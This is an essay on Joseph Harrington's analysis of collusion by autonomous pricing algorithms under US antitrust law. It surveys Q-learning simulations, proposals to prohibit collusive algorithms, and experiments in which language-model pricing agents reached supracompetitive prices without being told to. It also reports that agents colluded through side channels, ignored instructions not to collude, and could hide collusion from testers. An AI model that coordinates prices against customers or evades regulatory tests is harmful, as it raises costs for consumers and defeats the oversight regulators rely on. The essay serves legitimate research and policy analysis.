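# Joseph Harrington on collusion by autonomous pricing algorithms and antitrust law

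## What collusion is, and why the law punishes agreement instead

Joseph E. Harrington Jr. is an economist who studies cartels, groups of competing firms that coordinate to keep their prices high. He is the Patrick T. Harker Professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and previously taught at Johns Hopkins University. His Wharton faculty page lists more than 75 articles and describes his work on how real cartels operate and how an authority might detect them from outside. His books include *The Theory of Collusion and Competition Policy* (2017) and *Hub-and-Spoke Cartels* (2021), which he wrote with Luke Garrod and Matthew Olczak about cartels that a supplier or other intermediary organises.

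A theory of cartels has to explain why members don't undercut each other. The explanation is the rule each firm follows when it sets its price. A program can follow such a rule as well as a manager can, so the theory extends easily to pricing programs. In a 2017 conference talk, *Practices to be Explained and Policy Guidance to be Provided*, Harrington listed online markets with pricing algorithms among the topics that the theory of collusion still had to address. He gave the full argument in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), published in the 2018 volume of the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics*. He claims that if firms let programs set their prices, and the programs learn to collude without human help, the firms have not broken US antitrust law as courts now interpret it. He thinks this is a defect in the law.

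### Collusion as a pricing strategy

Under Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use pricing strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a supracompetitive price (one above what they would charge without coordinating) and punish it for departing from that price. Economists call such a strategy a reward–punishment scheme. The definition requires neither the secrecy nor the deal that "collusion" implies in ordinary speech, and it does not depend on local law.

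Harrington distinguishes collusion from the high prices it produces, which can also have other causes. If the firms in a market successfully lobby the government for a price floor above the competitive level, their customers may pay as much as a cartel would have charged. This is not collusion, because regulation keeps the price high, not each firm's fear of how its rivals would respond to a lower price. A competitive price can also be well above cost, because a firm may have some market power of its own.

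Harrington compares collusion to a contract that enforces itself. No court will make a cartel member honour its promises, so the other members have to punish undercutting themselves. The punishment must outweigh the gain from undercutting, and it must be credible, meaning that the other members will have an interest in carrying it out once someone has undercut them.

In his example, two firms, I and II, sell the same product and choose a low or a high price in every period. Each cell gives firm I's profit and then firm II's.

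| | Firm II: low price | Firm II: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I: low price** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **Firm I: high price** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

If the firms meet only once, each does better by pricing low, whatever the other does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if its rival prices low, and 6 instead of 4 if its rival prices high. So both price low and earn 2 each, although each would earn 4 if both priced high. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the low price is the competitive outcome.

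Repetition changes a firm's incentives because its rival can respond tomorrow to a price cut today. Harrington does not work through the arithmetic, but it can be done as follows. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, so that profit two periods away has weight δ². Suppose each firm prices high until one prices low, and then prices low forever. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which is 4/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts earns 6 once and 2 in every later period, or 6 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as profitable when 4 ≥ 6(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The threat to price low is credible because pricing low is the best response to a rival that prices low.

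Harrington gives more attention to a milder scheme, in which the punishment lasts one period. Each firm prices high if both charged the same price last time, and low if their prices differed. A firm that undercuts gains 2 at once (6 instead of 4) and loses 2 in the next period (2 instead of 4). The loss at least matches the gain only if 2δ ≥ 2, so δ, the weight on future profits, must equal 1. Harrington says the scheme will last if the firm gives enough weight to future profits, but with his numbers that means no discounting, and even then the undercutter breaks even. The scheme can work with some discounting if undercutting is less profitable. If the undercutter earns 5 instead of 6, the gain falls to 1, and a weight of 1/2 is again enough.

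A very simple program could store either scheme as a table of four prices, one for each pair of prices the firms might have charged last time.

### Why courts look for communication

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US statute used in cartel cases, makes it illegal to restrain trade by contract, combination or conspiracy. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. In practice, courts have replaced these three terms with one concept, an agreement among competitors to limit competition. The Court has described an agreement as "a meeting of minds" and as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

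Taken literally, those phrases describe collusion itself. If firms I and II both price high because each expects the other to follow the same scheme, their minds have met. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) points out that Donald Turner and Richard Posner, who opposed each other in the classic debate over such pricing, both accepted that it was concerted action but disagreed about what would happen if the law banned it.

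Courts nonetheless require more than a shared understanding. A plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, and Harrington finds that successful plaintiffs have almost always shown an overt act of communication. An explicit promise is enough, and so is a vaguer expression of intention that other firms rely on. In his account, communication produces collusion and collusion produces supracompetitive prices, but only the communication is illegal. A firm in the United States may charge a supracompetitive price, and may sustain it with an unspoken threat of retaliation, if it reached that price without communicating with its rivals. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and economists call it tacit collusion.

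Posner (2015), his opinion as a federal appeals judge in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, shows how far this permission extends. Customers had sued AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, which according to the complaint sold 90 percent of US text messaging. Between 2005 and 2008 the four companies had raised their price for a single message in ten steps, from as little as 2 cents to 20, while costs fell. A T-Mobile executive had called the latest increase "colusive" [sic] in an email. The court ruled against the customers. Posner wrote that a firm may raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise" and fearing the consequences if they do not, provided it does not communicate with them about it. He read the executive's email as evidence of tacit collusion at most.

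Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, explained why courts allow tacit collusion in a 1988 case about pipe couplings. He conceded that such pricing is undesirable but wrote, in words Harrington quotes, that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. A judge cannot very well order a firm to choose its prices while ignoring how its competitors will react.

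Posner developed the same worry in reply to Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor who had argued that the Sherman Act should cover tacit collusion. Every seller must charge some price, so if charging the price that maximises the industry's joint profit were an offence, a cautious seller might have to set its price at cost plus a reasonable return and be ready to prove it. Antitrust courts would then become utility regulators. A newcomer to a concentrated market would be even worse off, because it could become a tacit colluder just by matching the going price.

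Harrington traces the difficulty to a more basic problem, that nobody can observe a strategy. If one petrol station regularly raises its price and another soon follows, the wholesale price may have risen for both. Or the first station may have been proposing that both charge more, and the second may have followed because it expected the price to come straight back down otherwise. The posted prices would be the same in either case. To tell which happened, a court would have to know each manager's strategy, including what they would have done if the other had acted differently, and that exists only in the managers' heads. Economists can seldom infer it from market data with the confidence a conviction needs. A ban that firms cannot predict would also deter poorly, and deterrence is the law's main purpose. So courts target communication, which leaves evidence, as a proxy for the collusion that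 does the harm.

This account of the problem of proof is convincing, but it explains the problem of remedy less completely. Posner describes a firm that matches a rival's price increase because it fears that the rival will otherwise cut its price again, and he says that this is lawful. His example states the firm's reasoning in full, and it is reward–punishment reasoning. Knowing the firm's thoughts would not have changed his answer, because he did not know what he could order the firm to do instead. Sethi treats proof and remedy as separate obstacles, which seems right. Harrington's reply is that a court could forbid a pricing rule without dictating a price, but this is practical only if somebody can read the rule.

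### The argument that autonomous collusion is lawful

Harrington opens his article with two competing online booksellers. One manager, unhappy with her margins, installs a program that sets prices and revises its own pricing rule to increase profit. Harrington calls such a program an autonomous artificial agent. It has two parts: a pricing algorithm, which assigns a price to each market situation the program can distinguish, and a learning algorithm, which changes the pricing algorithm based on the profit it earns. The manager does not understand how the program works, and she does not know that her competitor has just installed a similar one. Profits dip slightly for a while, but then the programs learn a reward–punishment scheme, prices and profits rise, and both managers keep their software.

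Harrington assumes that this could happen, an assumption experimenters have since tested with learning agents. He argues that neither bookseller has violated Section 1.

1. **The programs did not communicate.** They used only the information that firms have under competition, such as past prices and sales, and posted nothing extraneous that might serve as a message. Anything that passed between them passed through prices.
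2. **The managers shared no understanding.** Each adopted a program independently and did not foresee that collusion would result. If they later find out that they both use such programs, that still gives them no mutual understanding to limit competition.
3. **The programs shared no understanding either.** A company answers for its employees and might conceivably answer for its software, but then the software itself would have to be capable of a meeting of minds.
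4. **So there was no agreement,** since no agent in either firm, human or artificial, was party to one. Without an agreement there is no violation.

Harrington supports the claim about programs with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the book to pass back correct answers. They think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, follows formal rules, and that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. If he is right, two pricing programs can respond to each other's prices and end up coordinated without either understanding that it is restraining competition, so they cannot have a mutual understanding.

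Searle has many critics, and Harrington does not rely on him alone. He says that even a program that understood something would also need a conception of another mind. Without one, firm I's program could not grasp that firm II's program prices high because it expects firm I's program to do the same. He allows that this may not be difficult to achieve, since programs can read other programs. He ultimately relies on a prediction that judges are unlikely to accept that software can make an agreement. He traces the whole argument to the Heath lecture he gave at the University of Florida in 2012. He also cites a 2017 paper in which the US Justice Department took a similar view, saying that firms that independently adopt the same or similar algorithms are unlikely to face liability.

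Harrington also says that firms adopt a collusive strategy only when they believe that others have adopted it, which requires some mutual understanding. Programs have no understanding, so this belief must explain only why human managers adopt the strategy, while a program can reach it by trial and error. Collusion requires only that firms all use the strategy, but agreement also requires mutual understanding, so autonomous programs could produce collusion without agreement.

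### How well the premises hold

Three lawyers at the firm Hausfeld, whom Harrington quotes, raised an early objection in 2017. They wrote that software is always the product of its programmers, who can program it to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington asks what compliance would mean. Under current law, programs would have to avoid communicating in ways forbidden to managers. That would rule out coordinating by exchanging arbitrary messages but allow coordinating through prices.

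This exchange shows how heavily the argument depends on the absence of communication. Even if a court attributes every decision of the software to the firm that runs it, the firm has done only what the text messaging companies were free to do. The Chinese Room therefore matters only to a court that no longer requires communication. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, likewise sees no antitrust problem in programs being tools rather than market participants. But he is discussing software that manages a cartel, where the users themselves can make the agreement.

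Harrington's assumption that managers do not know their pricing programs might collude has held up least well. When he wrote, agents had learned to collude only in very simplified simulations. A manager today can read about more experiments, and might buy a pricing program hoping it will learn to collude with a competitor's. Her private hope is not the mutual understanding that liability requires. If both managers have read the same research and each guesses that the other has too, they come much closer to a mutual understanding. But they still have not communicated, and each is doing roughly what Posner allowed, which is to act in the expectation that a competitor will do the same.

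The Justice Department has begun to talk about such managers. Daniel Glad, a department official, discussed the criminal risks of algorithmic pricing in a speech that A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Signals Criminal Risk for AI Powered Algorithmic Pricing Tools* dates to May 14, 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), he said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". On that view, an autonomous agent does not protect a principal who knowingly uses it to achieve what could not lawfully be done directly. Harrington's booksellers do not meet that last condition, because tacit collusion involves no agreement and *can* lawfully be done directly. PYMNTS quotes Glad as saying "Software cannot launder collusion", which rejects the excuse that the computer did it, but also reports that prosecutors still have to prove both an agreement and intent.

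Language models make it harder to claim that programs cannot share an understanding, since a pricing agent built on one can write out its plan in plain English before it sets a price. Searle would object that a program can produce fluent sentences without understanding them, but a judge is more likely to read the agent's log than to settle that question. Suppose the log records that the agent will hold its price while its rival does and cut it if the rival cuts. If the agent's prices match this plan, few human colluders will have left such good evidence of a reward–punishment scheme. The log would be evidence of collusion, but under the reasoning of the text messaging case, one firm's written expectations about another do not amount to an agreement. The greater legal danger for the firm is that an agent able to write plans can also write to its competitor's agent, and Harrington's argument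 was never meant to protect such communication.

Sethi accepts much of this picture of current practice but rejects the conclusion. Sethi argues that tacit collusion is already concerted action, and that courts tolerate it only because a ban would do more harm than good, since they could not reliably prove the offence and could not remedy it without controlling prices or suppressing public price information. Sethi thinks neither problem applies to a collusive algorithm, because experts can examine and test it and a court can order a firm to replace it. Sethi would therefore class its use as a "tacit agreement", meaning coordination through an avoidable practice with no real efficiency to justify it, and Section 1 would cover it without new legislation.

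The Supreme Court has supported this reading by saying that agreements may be "tacit or express". But the reading would require judges to define agreement by its economic effects, whereas the courts in the decisions Harrington surveys define it by how firms reached their understanding. The reading is weakest when managers did not foresee the collusion. Sethi describes a tacit agreement as involving "an intentional and avoidable step beyond mere interdependence", and the booksellers' only intentional step was to buy software that promised higher profits. Sethi answers that Section 1 does not require shared intent, but a court would have to be persuaded of that too. Harrington's view seems to be the safer prediction of what judges would do, though it has had little testing because the scholarly arguments that the Sherman Act cannot reach autonomous collusion are, as Sethi says, "only anticipatory".

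## Whether pricing agents learn to collude

Harrington assumes that the booksellers' programs collude. In the same article, he examines that assumption by asking whether an autonomous agent can carry out a collusive strategy, whether it can learn one by itself in a simple simulation, and whether it can learn one in a real market. In 2018 he answered yes to the first two. About real markets he wrote, "We do not know, and I am skeptical of anyone who thinks they know." He thought it prudent to prepare the law anyway, since nobody could dismiss the possibility.

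A pricing program needs only a table of four prices to carry out a collusive strategy, but learning such a strategy is harder. The program has to find a good table on its own, and the best table depends on the competitor's program, which is changing its table at the same time.

### How Q-learning works

Most of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. In the two-firm example, the program distinguishes four situations, or states, one for each pair of prices the firms might have charged last period. It can answer each state with a low or a high price, so it stores eight numbers, its Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total profit, with later profit counting for less, that the firm will earn if it charges that price now and the best prices afterwards. In every period the program goes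 through the same steps:

1. It looks up the current state and charges the price with the higher Q-value.
2. Occasionally, with a small probability, it charges the other price as an experiment.
3. It observes its profit and the competitor's price, which together with its own price gives the new state.
4. It revises the one Q-value it has just tested and leaves the other seven alone.

The revision follows a formula:

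new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new state)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is again the weight on next period's profit.

Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.95 and firm II always prices low. Pricing low forever is then worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 to firm I. Suppose its program's estimate of the value of pricing high after both firms priced low is 30. If it experiments with the high price, it earns 1 and reaches a state where its best value is 40, so the estimate rises to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 × 40) = 30.9. The correct value is 39, so the program will have to repeat this unprofitable experiment many times before its estimate is about right. If firm II's program changes its behaviour in the meantime, the correct value changes too.

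The same formula can teach a program to avoid undercutting a competitor that retaliates, even though nobody has programmed a threat. Undercutting earns 6 immediately, but if the competitor then prices low, the program ends up in a state with a low best value. The next time the program undercuts, that low value enters the formula and reduces the estimated value of undercutting.

Harrington relied on simulations of this simple market that Emilio Calvano and three co-authors ran in 2018. They started both programs with Q-values that made them price competitively, let them interact for a million periods, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 18.3 percent of the runs, the programs ended up competing, with the low price in every state. They learned the one-period punishment scheme in 43 percent of runs, and a collusive strategy of some kind, including this one, in more than half. Programs that started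 from competition took 165,000 periods on average to learn to collude. Harrington points out that this is about 115 days if they set a price every minute. It would take about 450 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

The 43 percent is a little puzzling, because with the profits in Harrington's table and a δ of 0.95, a firm whose competitor uses the one-period punishment earns a total of 80 by always pricing high, but about 81 by undercutting every other period. Either the simulated firms had different profits from those in the table, or the programs settled on a strategy slightly less profitable than undercutting. A program that learns by trial and error could easily miss a difference that small.

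### The price-cut test

The published study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used a richer market. Each of its two programs chose from 15 prices, and therefore had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The firms' products were similar but not identical, so a competitive firm could still make a profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

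The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and rate of experimentation, average profit ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. Profits were lower with three or four firms, but still well above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues adopted Harrington's definition of collusion and looked for the punishment, rather than treating high prices as proof. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually raised their prices again. This usually took five to seven periods, according to the summary in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the study.

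Two further checks suggest that the programs had learned to avoid punishment. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to the future, the profit measure fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, roughly as theory predicts. It rose slightly at still lower weights, which they attribute to a side effect on learning. They also calculated each program's best response to its competitor's final strategy. With the settings they studied most closely, both programs were playing a best response in about half the sessions, and the average loss from not playing one was 0.2 percent.

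Harrington told a reporter that he had been hoping to see a study like this. In Competition Policy International's *EU Study Finds That Algorithms Could Collude on Prices*, he calls an early version of it "the first step toward establishing that algorithms can collude in reasonably complex environments".

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, has since translated the original Fortran code into Python and obtained the same profit gains and price wars, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the results. But critics dispute what the price wars mean, and a replication in the same simulated market cannot settle that.

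### Collusion or failed learning

Den Boer and colleagues went back to a market with two prices, where they could work out which pairs of strategies were collusive. They found that the programs did not learn these strategies systematically, and that many of the high prices came from other strategies. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut.

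The two-firm example shows why the price-cut test can mislead. With a δ of 0.95, the one-period punishment is too mild to make undercutting unprofitable, but a forced cut would still bring prices down for a period and then back up. That retaliation would not be the reason for the high price. The best-response calculation is therefore better evidence than the price war, and it clearly supports collusion in only about half the sessions.

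A program may also keep a high price because it has not learned that a lower one would earn more. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, whose work den Boer and colleagues summarise, suggest that too little experimentation explains part of what they call "seemingly collusive outcomes". *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices (2026)* describes firms that price too high because they estimate demand with the wrong model. These firms' customers pay more, but no threat keeps prices high, so the firms are not colluding by Harrington's definition.

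John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes made pricing programs learn faster by having them also update the values of prices they had not charged, using the profit those prices would have earned. Prices then became competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the important difference was how programs explore, and reaffirmed that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. This defends the original result but makes it depend on a design choice. A firm that knows roughly how its customers respond to price has good reason to use that knowledge, and its program would then be closer to the ones that set competitive prices.

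The most damaging objection is that the programs take too long to learn to collude. In the 2020 study they needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. With a δ of 0.95, profit 100 periods away has a weight of less than 1 percent, so a firm with these preferences would practically ignore profits from collusion that arrived so late. Den Boer and colleagues argue for judging a pricing program by the firm's actual objective, and they found that a simple alternative could outperform Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues suggested that a firm could train its program in advance, in a simulation. But Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in 2022 that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market.

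The critics accept that algorithms could learn to collude. Den Boer and colleagues say that it "should certainly be possible" to build a program that prices well and learns to collude, but that Q-learning is not such a program. They object more to the evidence for Harrington's assumption than to the assumption itself.

### Language models as pricing agents

A language model needs no training period in the market, so the objection about training time does not apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 control of each of two firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they claim to be the first to run such an experiment.

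Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period the model received its firm's cost, its own recent sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written the period before. It then wrote new plans and chose a price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

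The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the version that stressed profit, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of collusion. This makes Harrington's example of the innocent bookseller more realistic, since she could now set up a pricing agent with only a subscription and a paragraph of instructions in ordinary English.

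Fish and colleagues also tested whether the threat of a price war was keeping prices high. They reset runs to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. This raised the agent's price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount, so the agents' written concerns do affect what they charge.

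The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the instructions that stressed profit, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period. With the other instructions, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Further small cuts followed, but the retaliation was mild. However, these estimates come from ordinary price movements, and an agent might respond more strongly to a large cut.

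Harrington suggested one of the tests. In theory, a firm that cares less about the future has less to fear from punishment and should price lower. So the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. The researchers did not specify how much to discount the future, and collusion can survive moderate discounting. Even so, Q-learning profits fell steeply once the discount factor δ was low enough, and this contrast is a reason to doubt that these agents weigh future losses against present gains as the theory describes.

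Fish and colleagues got the same result in February 2026, when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They also cite an experiment that Andon Labs published in 2026, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

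### Markets that mix models

In these experiments both firms used the same model, which might make coordination unusually easy. Real competitors may buy models from different developers. *Institutional AI* (2026) paired models from different developers in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched pairs. An instruction not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

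Lee's own experiment had four firms and used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee tested each model in a market where all four firms used it, every pair of models in a market split evenly between them, and all four models in a market where each firm used a different one. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the single-model markets and some of the mixed ones, with profit on the same scale as before (0 for competition, 1 for monopoly).

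| Models running the four firms | Profit measure | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One firm per model | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

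Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets averaged 0.31, against 0.40 for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the market with one firm per model was clearly less profitable than the single-model average, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. The GPT figure reflects prices that drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, rather than competition.

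Lee calls the profitable outcomes collusion, but many of them may not meet Harrington's definition. When a competitor undercut a Gemini firm after the first 30 periods, the firm lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude firms did so only 18 percent of the time. Some of the undercuts were as small as a cent, which a firm might sensibly ignore. But by Lee's calculation, a firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. If the others seldom retaliated, the agents were missing an easy gain, which looks more like the failure to experiment that the critics describe than like fear of punishment.

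Four of the Gemini runs are even harder to describe as successful collusion. The agents all opened at 3.00, stayed there, and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. A court that reads an agent's log for evidence of collusion should check whether the strategy in the log works.

Lee acknowledges that the exact ranking will not last, because developers replace their models every few months. Lee also tested only the cheapest models, with one set of instructions. The experiment is better evidence of large differences in results between models than of how any one developer's models behave.

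### What real markets can show

The best-known field study is of German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from abrupt changes in their pricing behaviour, such as how often they changed prices. Lee reports that in areas with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted software but not when only one had.

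This pattern counts against the most innocent explanation, that the software merely helped a station judge demand, because a single adopter should then have benefited too. But it does not show that the programs *learned* to collude. The researchers observed prices, not the rules that produced them, and a court has the same difficulty when it tries to infer a manager's strategy from posted prices. The software might have learned a reward–punishment scheme, or its designers might have programmed it to match a competitor's price. A supplier with both stations as customers might also have set their prices with both in mind. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, cites the study as evidence that a third party's pricing algorithm raised prices, and adds that competition agencies in Brazil and Canada are investigating petrol markets. He also cites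 research on US apartment rents in this context.

Newer evidence shows that such software is spreading, but not what it learns. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), whom Fish and colleagues cite, found that the share of pricing jobs related to AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. A firm can increase its markup by pricing better, without any coordination. Fish and colleagues also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have begun to use generative AI in pricing. Harrington's 2018 question of whether agents learn to collude in real markets therefore remains open.

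His own use of the term has become broader. In 2024 he, Abada, Lambin and Janusz Meylahn wrote that it was premature to define algorithmic collusion precisely, and provisionally defined it as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce "without human design to produce those outcomes". This includes Lee's high prices whether or not a threat supports them, while the definition in the 2018 article requires a reward–punishment scheme. The broader definition suits research into harm to customers but is less useful for deciding which programs to ban, because a ban on reward–punishment schemes would not affect prices that stay high without them.

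By January 2026 Harrington was writing more confidently about a different danger. He says the risk of a conspiracy "is real whenever a common agent is recommending prices to competitors". The company that designs the algorithm then already has the competitors as clients, so no program has to discover collusion by trial and error.

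## The proposal to prohibit collusive pricing algorithms

Courts punish communication because they cannot see a manager's pricing strategy. A program's strategy is in its code and stored numbers, where an expert can look for it. Harrington bases his proposal on this difference. If a court can find the reward–punishment scheme, the law can forbid it without requiring proof that anyone communicated.

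Harrington proposes a per se prohibition on pricing algorithms with certain properties that support supracompetitive prices. Under a per se rule, a firm cannot defend its algorithm by pointing to the algorithm's benefits. The firm could still charge any price, provided it did not use a prohibited algorithm to set it.

### What the ban would cover

Harrington illustrates the ban with his market of two firms and two prices. Every collusive strategy in that market makes a firm's price depend on its competitor's previous price, so the law would forbid that dependence.

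Harrington presented the proposal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, in November 2018, at its hearings on *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*. That morning Bruce Hoffman, a senior FTC official giving his personal views, asked whether the solution to algorithmic collusion was to make companies "program their algorithms to behave irrationally". The example of the two-price market suggests that this would be unnecessary. If neither program can react to the other, neither can punish a price cut. A program that undercuts then earns 6 instead of 4 and loses nothing later, so the low price becomes the rational choice.

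Harrington says in a footnote that he does not propose this rule for real markets, where a firm has legitimate reasons to look at its competitors' prices. Even in his example, a program could still punish a competitor for undercutting it by responding to its own profit instead of the competitor's price. Earning 1 instead of 4 after charging the high price would indicate that the competitor had undercut it. Harrington describes the same problem in efforts to stop programs from discriminating. A lender can remove race from its data, but the program may still use a borrower's address as a substitute.

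### Reading the code and testing the program

Reading the code could work for a Q-learning program, which keeps its estimates in a table. Suppose firm II prices high as long as both firms did so last time, and otherwise prices low forever. With Harrington's profits and a δ (the weight on next period's profit) of 0.95, a fully trained program at firm I would hold these values:

| Prices last period | Value of pricing low | Value of pricing high | Price it charges |
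|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both high | 44 | 80 | High |
| Anything else | 40 | 39 | Low |

An expert can read the strategy from the table by taking the higher value in each row. The values also explain why the strategy keeps to the high price. Doing so is worth 80, while undercutting earns 6 at once and then leads to a price war worth 40, for a total of 6 + 0.95 × 40 = 44.

The method gets harder as the table grows, and it fails for programs that store their pricing rule in a neural network, because the network's millions of numbers mean little to a reader. Harrington therefore expects courts to rely on dynamic testing, in which an expert feeds the program market conditions and records the prices it sets.

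Harrington concedes two difficulties with testing a pricing program. First, the program may accept far more combinations of prices, costs and demand than anyone could try. He proposes varying only the competitors' prices and repeating the test for a representative sample of the other conditions. Second, the program keeps learning, so the version examined in court may differ from the one that set the suspicious prices a year earlier. Harrington hopes that the relevant properties change slowly. Requiring firms to keep dated copies of their programs would help more, but he does not suggest it.

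Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, are less hopeful about testing. The conditions in the test may differ from those in the market, and a firm could hide collusion from the tester, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A test can show that a program colludes under some condition, but not that it never colludes.

Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, raised a deeper problem at the FTC hearing. In many competitive markets, firms answer a price cut with another price cut. An expert who sees a program do this cannot call it punishment without knowing what strategies the program was playing against. Kühn preferred to look for people who had tried to design a collusive program, since such people leave ordinary evidence. Harrington sympathised with the difficulty but replied that collusion is a distinct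 kind of conduct, not just slightly weaker competition, so research should be able to identify its distinguishing features.

A court could partly address Kühn's point by running both firms' programs together. But the legality of firm I's program would then depend on firm II's, which firm I cannot inspect. Harrington wants companies to monitor their own programs for compliance, which requires a test they can run without a rival's program.

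### How accurate the test must be

To compare possible definitions of a prohibited algorithm, Harrington uses a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(found prohibited | collusive) ÷ Pr(found prohibited | competitive)

A broader definition catches more collusive algorithms but also more competitive ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test catches 80 percent of collusive algorithms and 5 percent of competitive ones. If 1 percent of algorithms are collusive and an agency tests 10,000, it will catch 80 of the 100 collusive algorithms and 495 of the 9,900 competitive ones. Only about 14 percent of the 575 algorithms caught are collusive, even though the test is 16 times as likely to catch a collusive algorithm as a competitive one.

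The agency's findings would be much more reliable if it tested only firms whose prices already looked suspicious. If 30 percent of those firms used collusive algorithms, again an invented figure, the same test would be correct for 87 percent of the firms it flagged. At the FTC hearing, Harrington urged agencies to screen market data for signs of collusion. He had recently met 25 to 30 chief economists of competition authorities, and about two-thirds said their agencies did some screening. The US Justice Department was among those that did not.

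A test can have a high ratio and still miss nearly all collusion. One that caught 1 percent of collusive algorithms and 0.01 percent of competitive ones would have a ratio of 100. Harrington therefore looks for a reasonably high ratio rather than the highest possible one.

### The research programme

Harrington does not say which properties the law should forbid. He proposes to find them by experiment:

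1. Build simulated markets in which learning algorithms sometimes produce competitive prices and sometimes supracompetitive ones, and vary the algorithms and the market conditions.
2. Inspect or test the resulting pricing algorithms for properties that appear when prices are supracompetitive but not when they are competitive.
3. Run the simulations again with algorithms that cannot adopt those properties, and check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay undistorted.

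The programme's first step is weak because it sorts the results by price, whereas Harrington defines collusion by strategy. Step 2 could therefore easily pick out signs of failed learning as well as signs of punishment.

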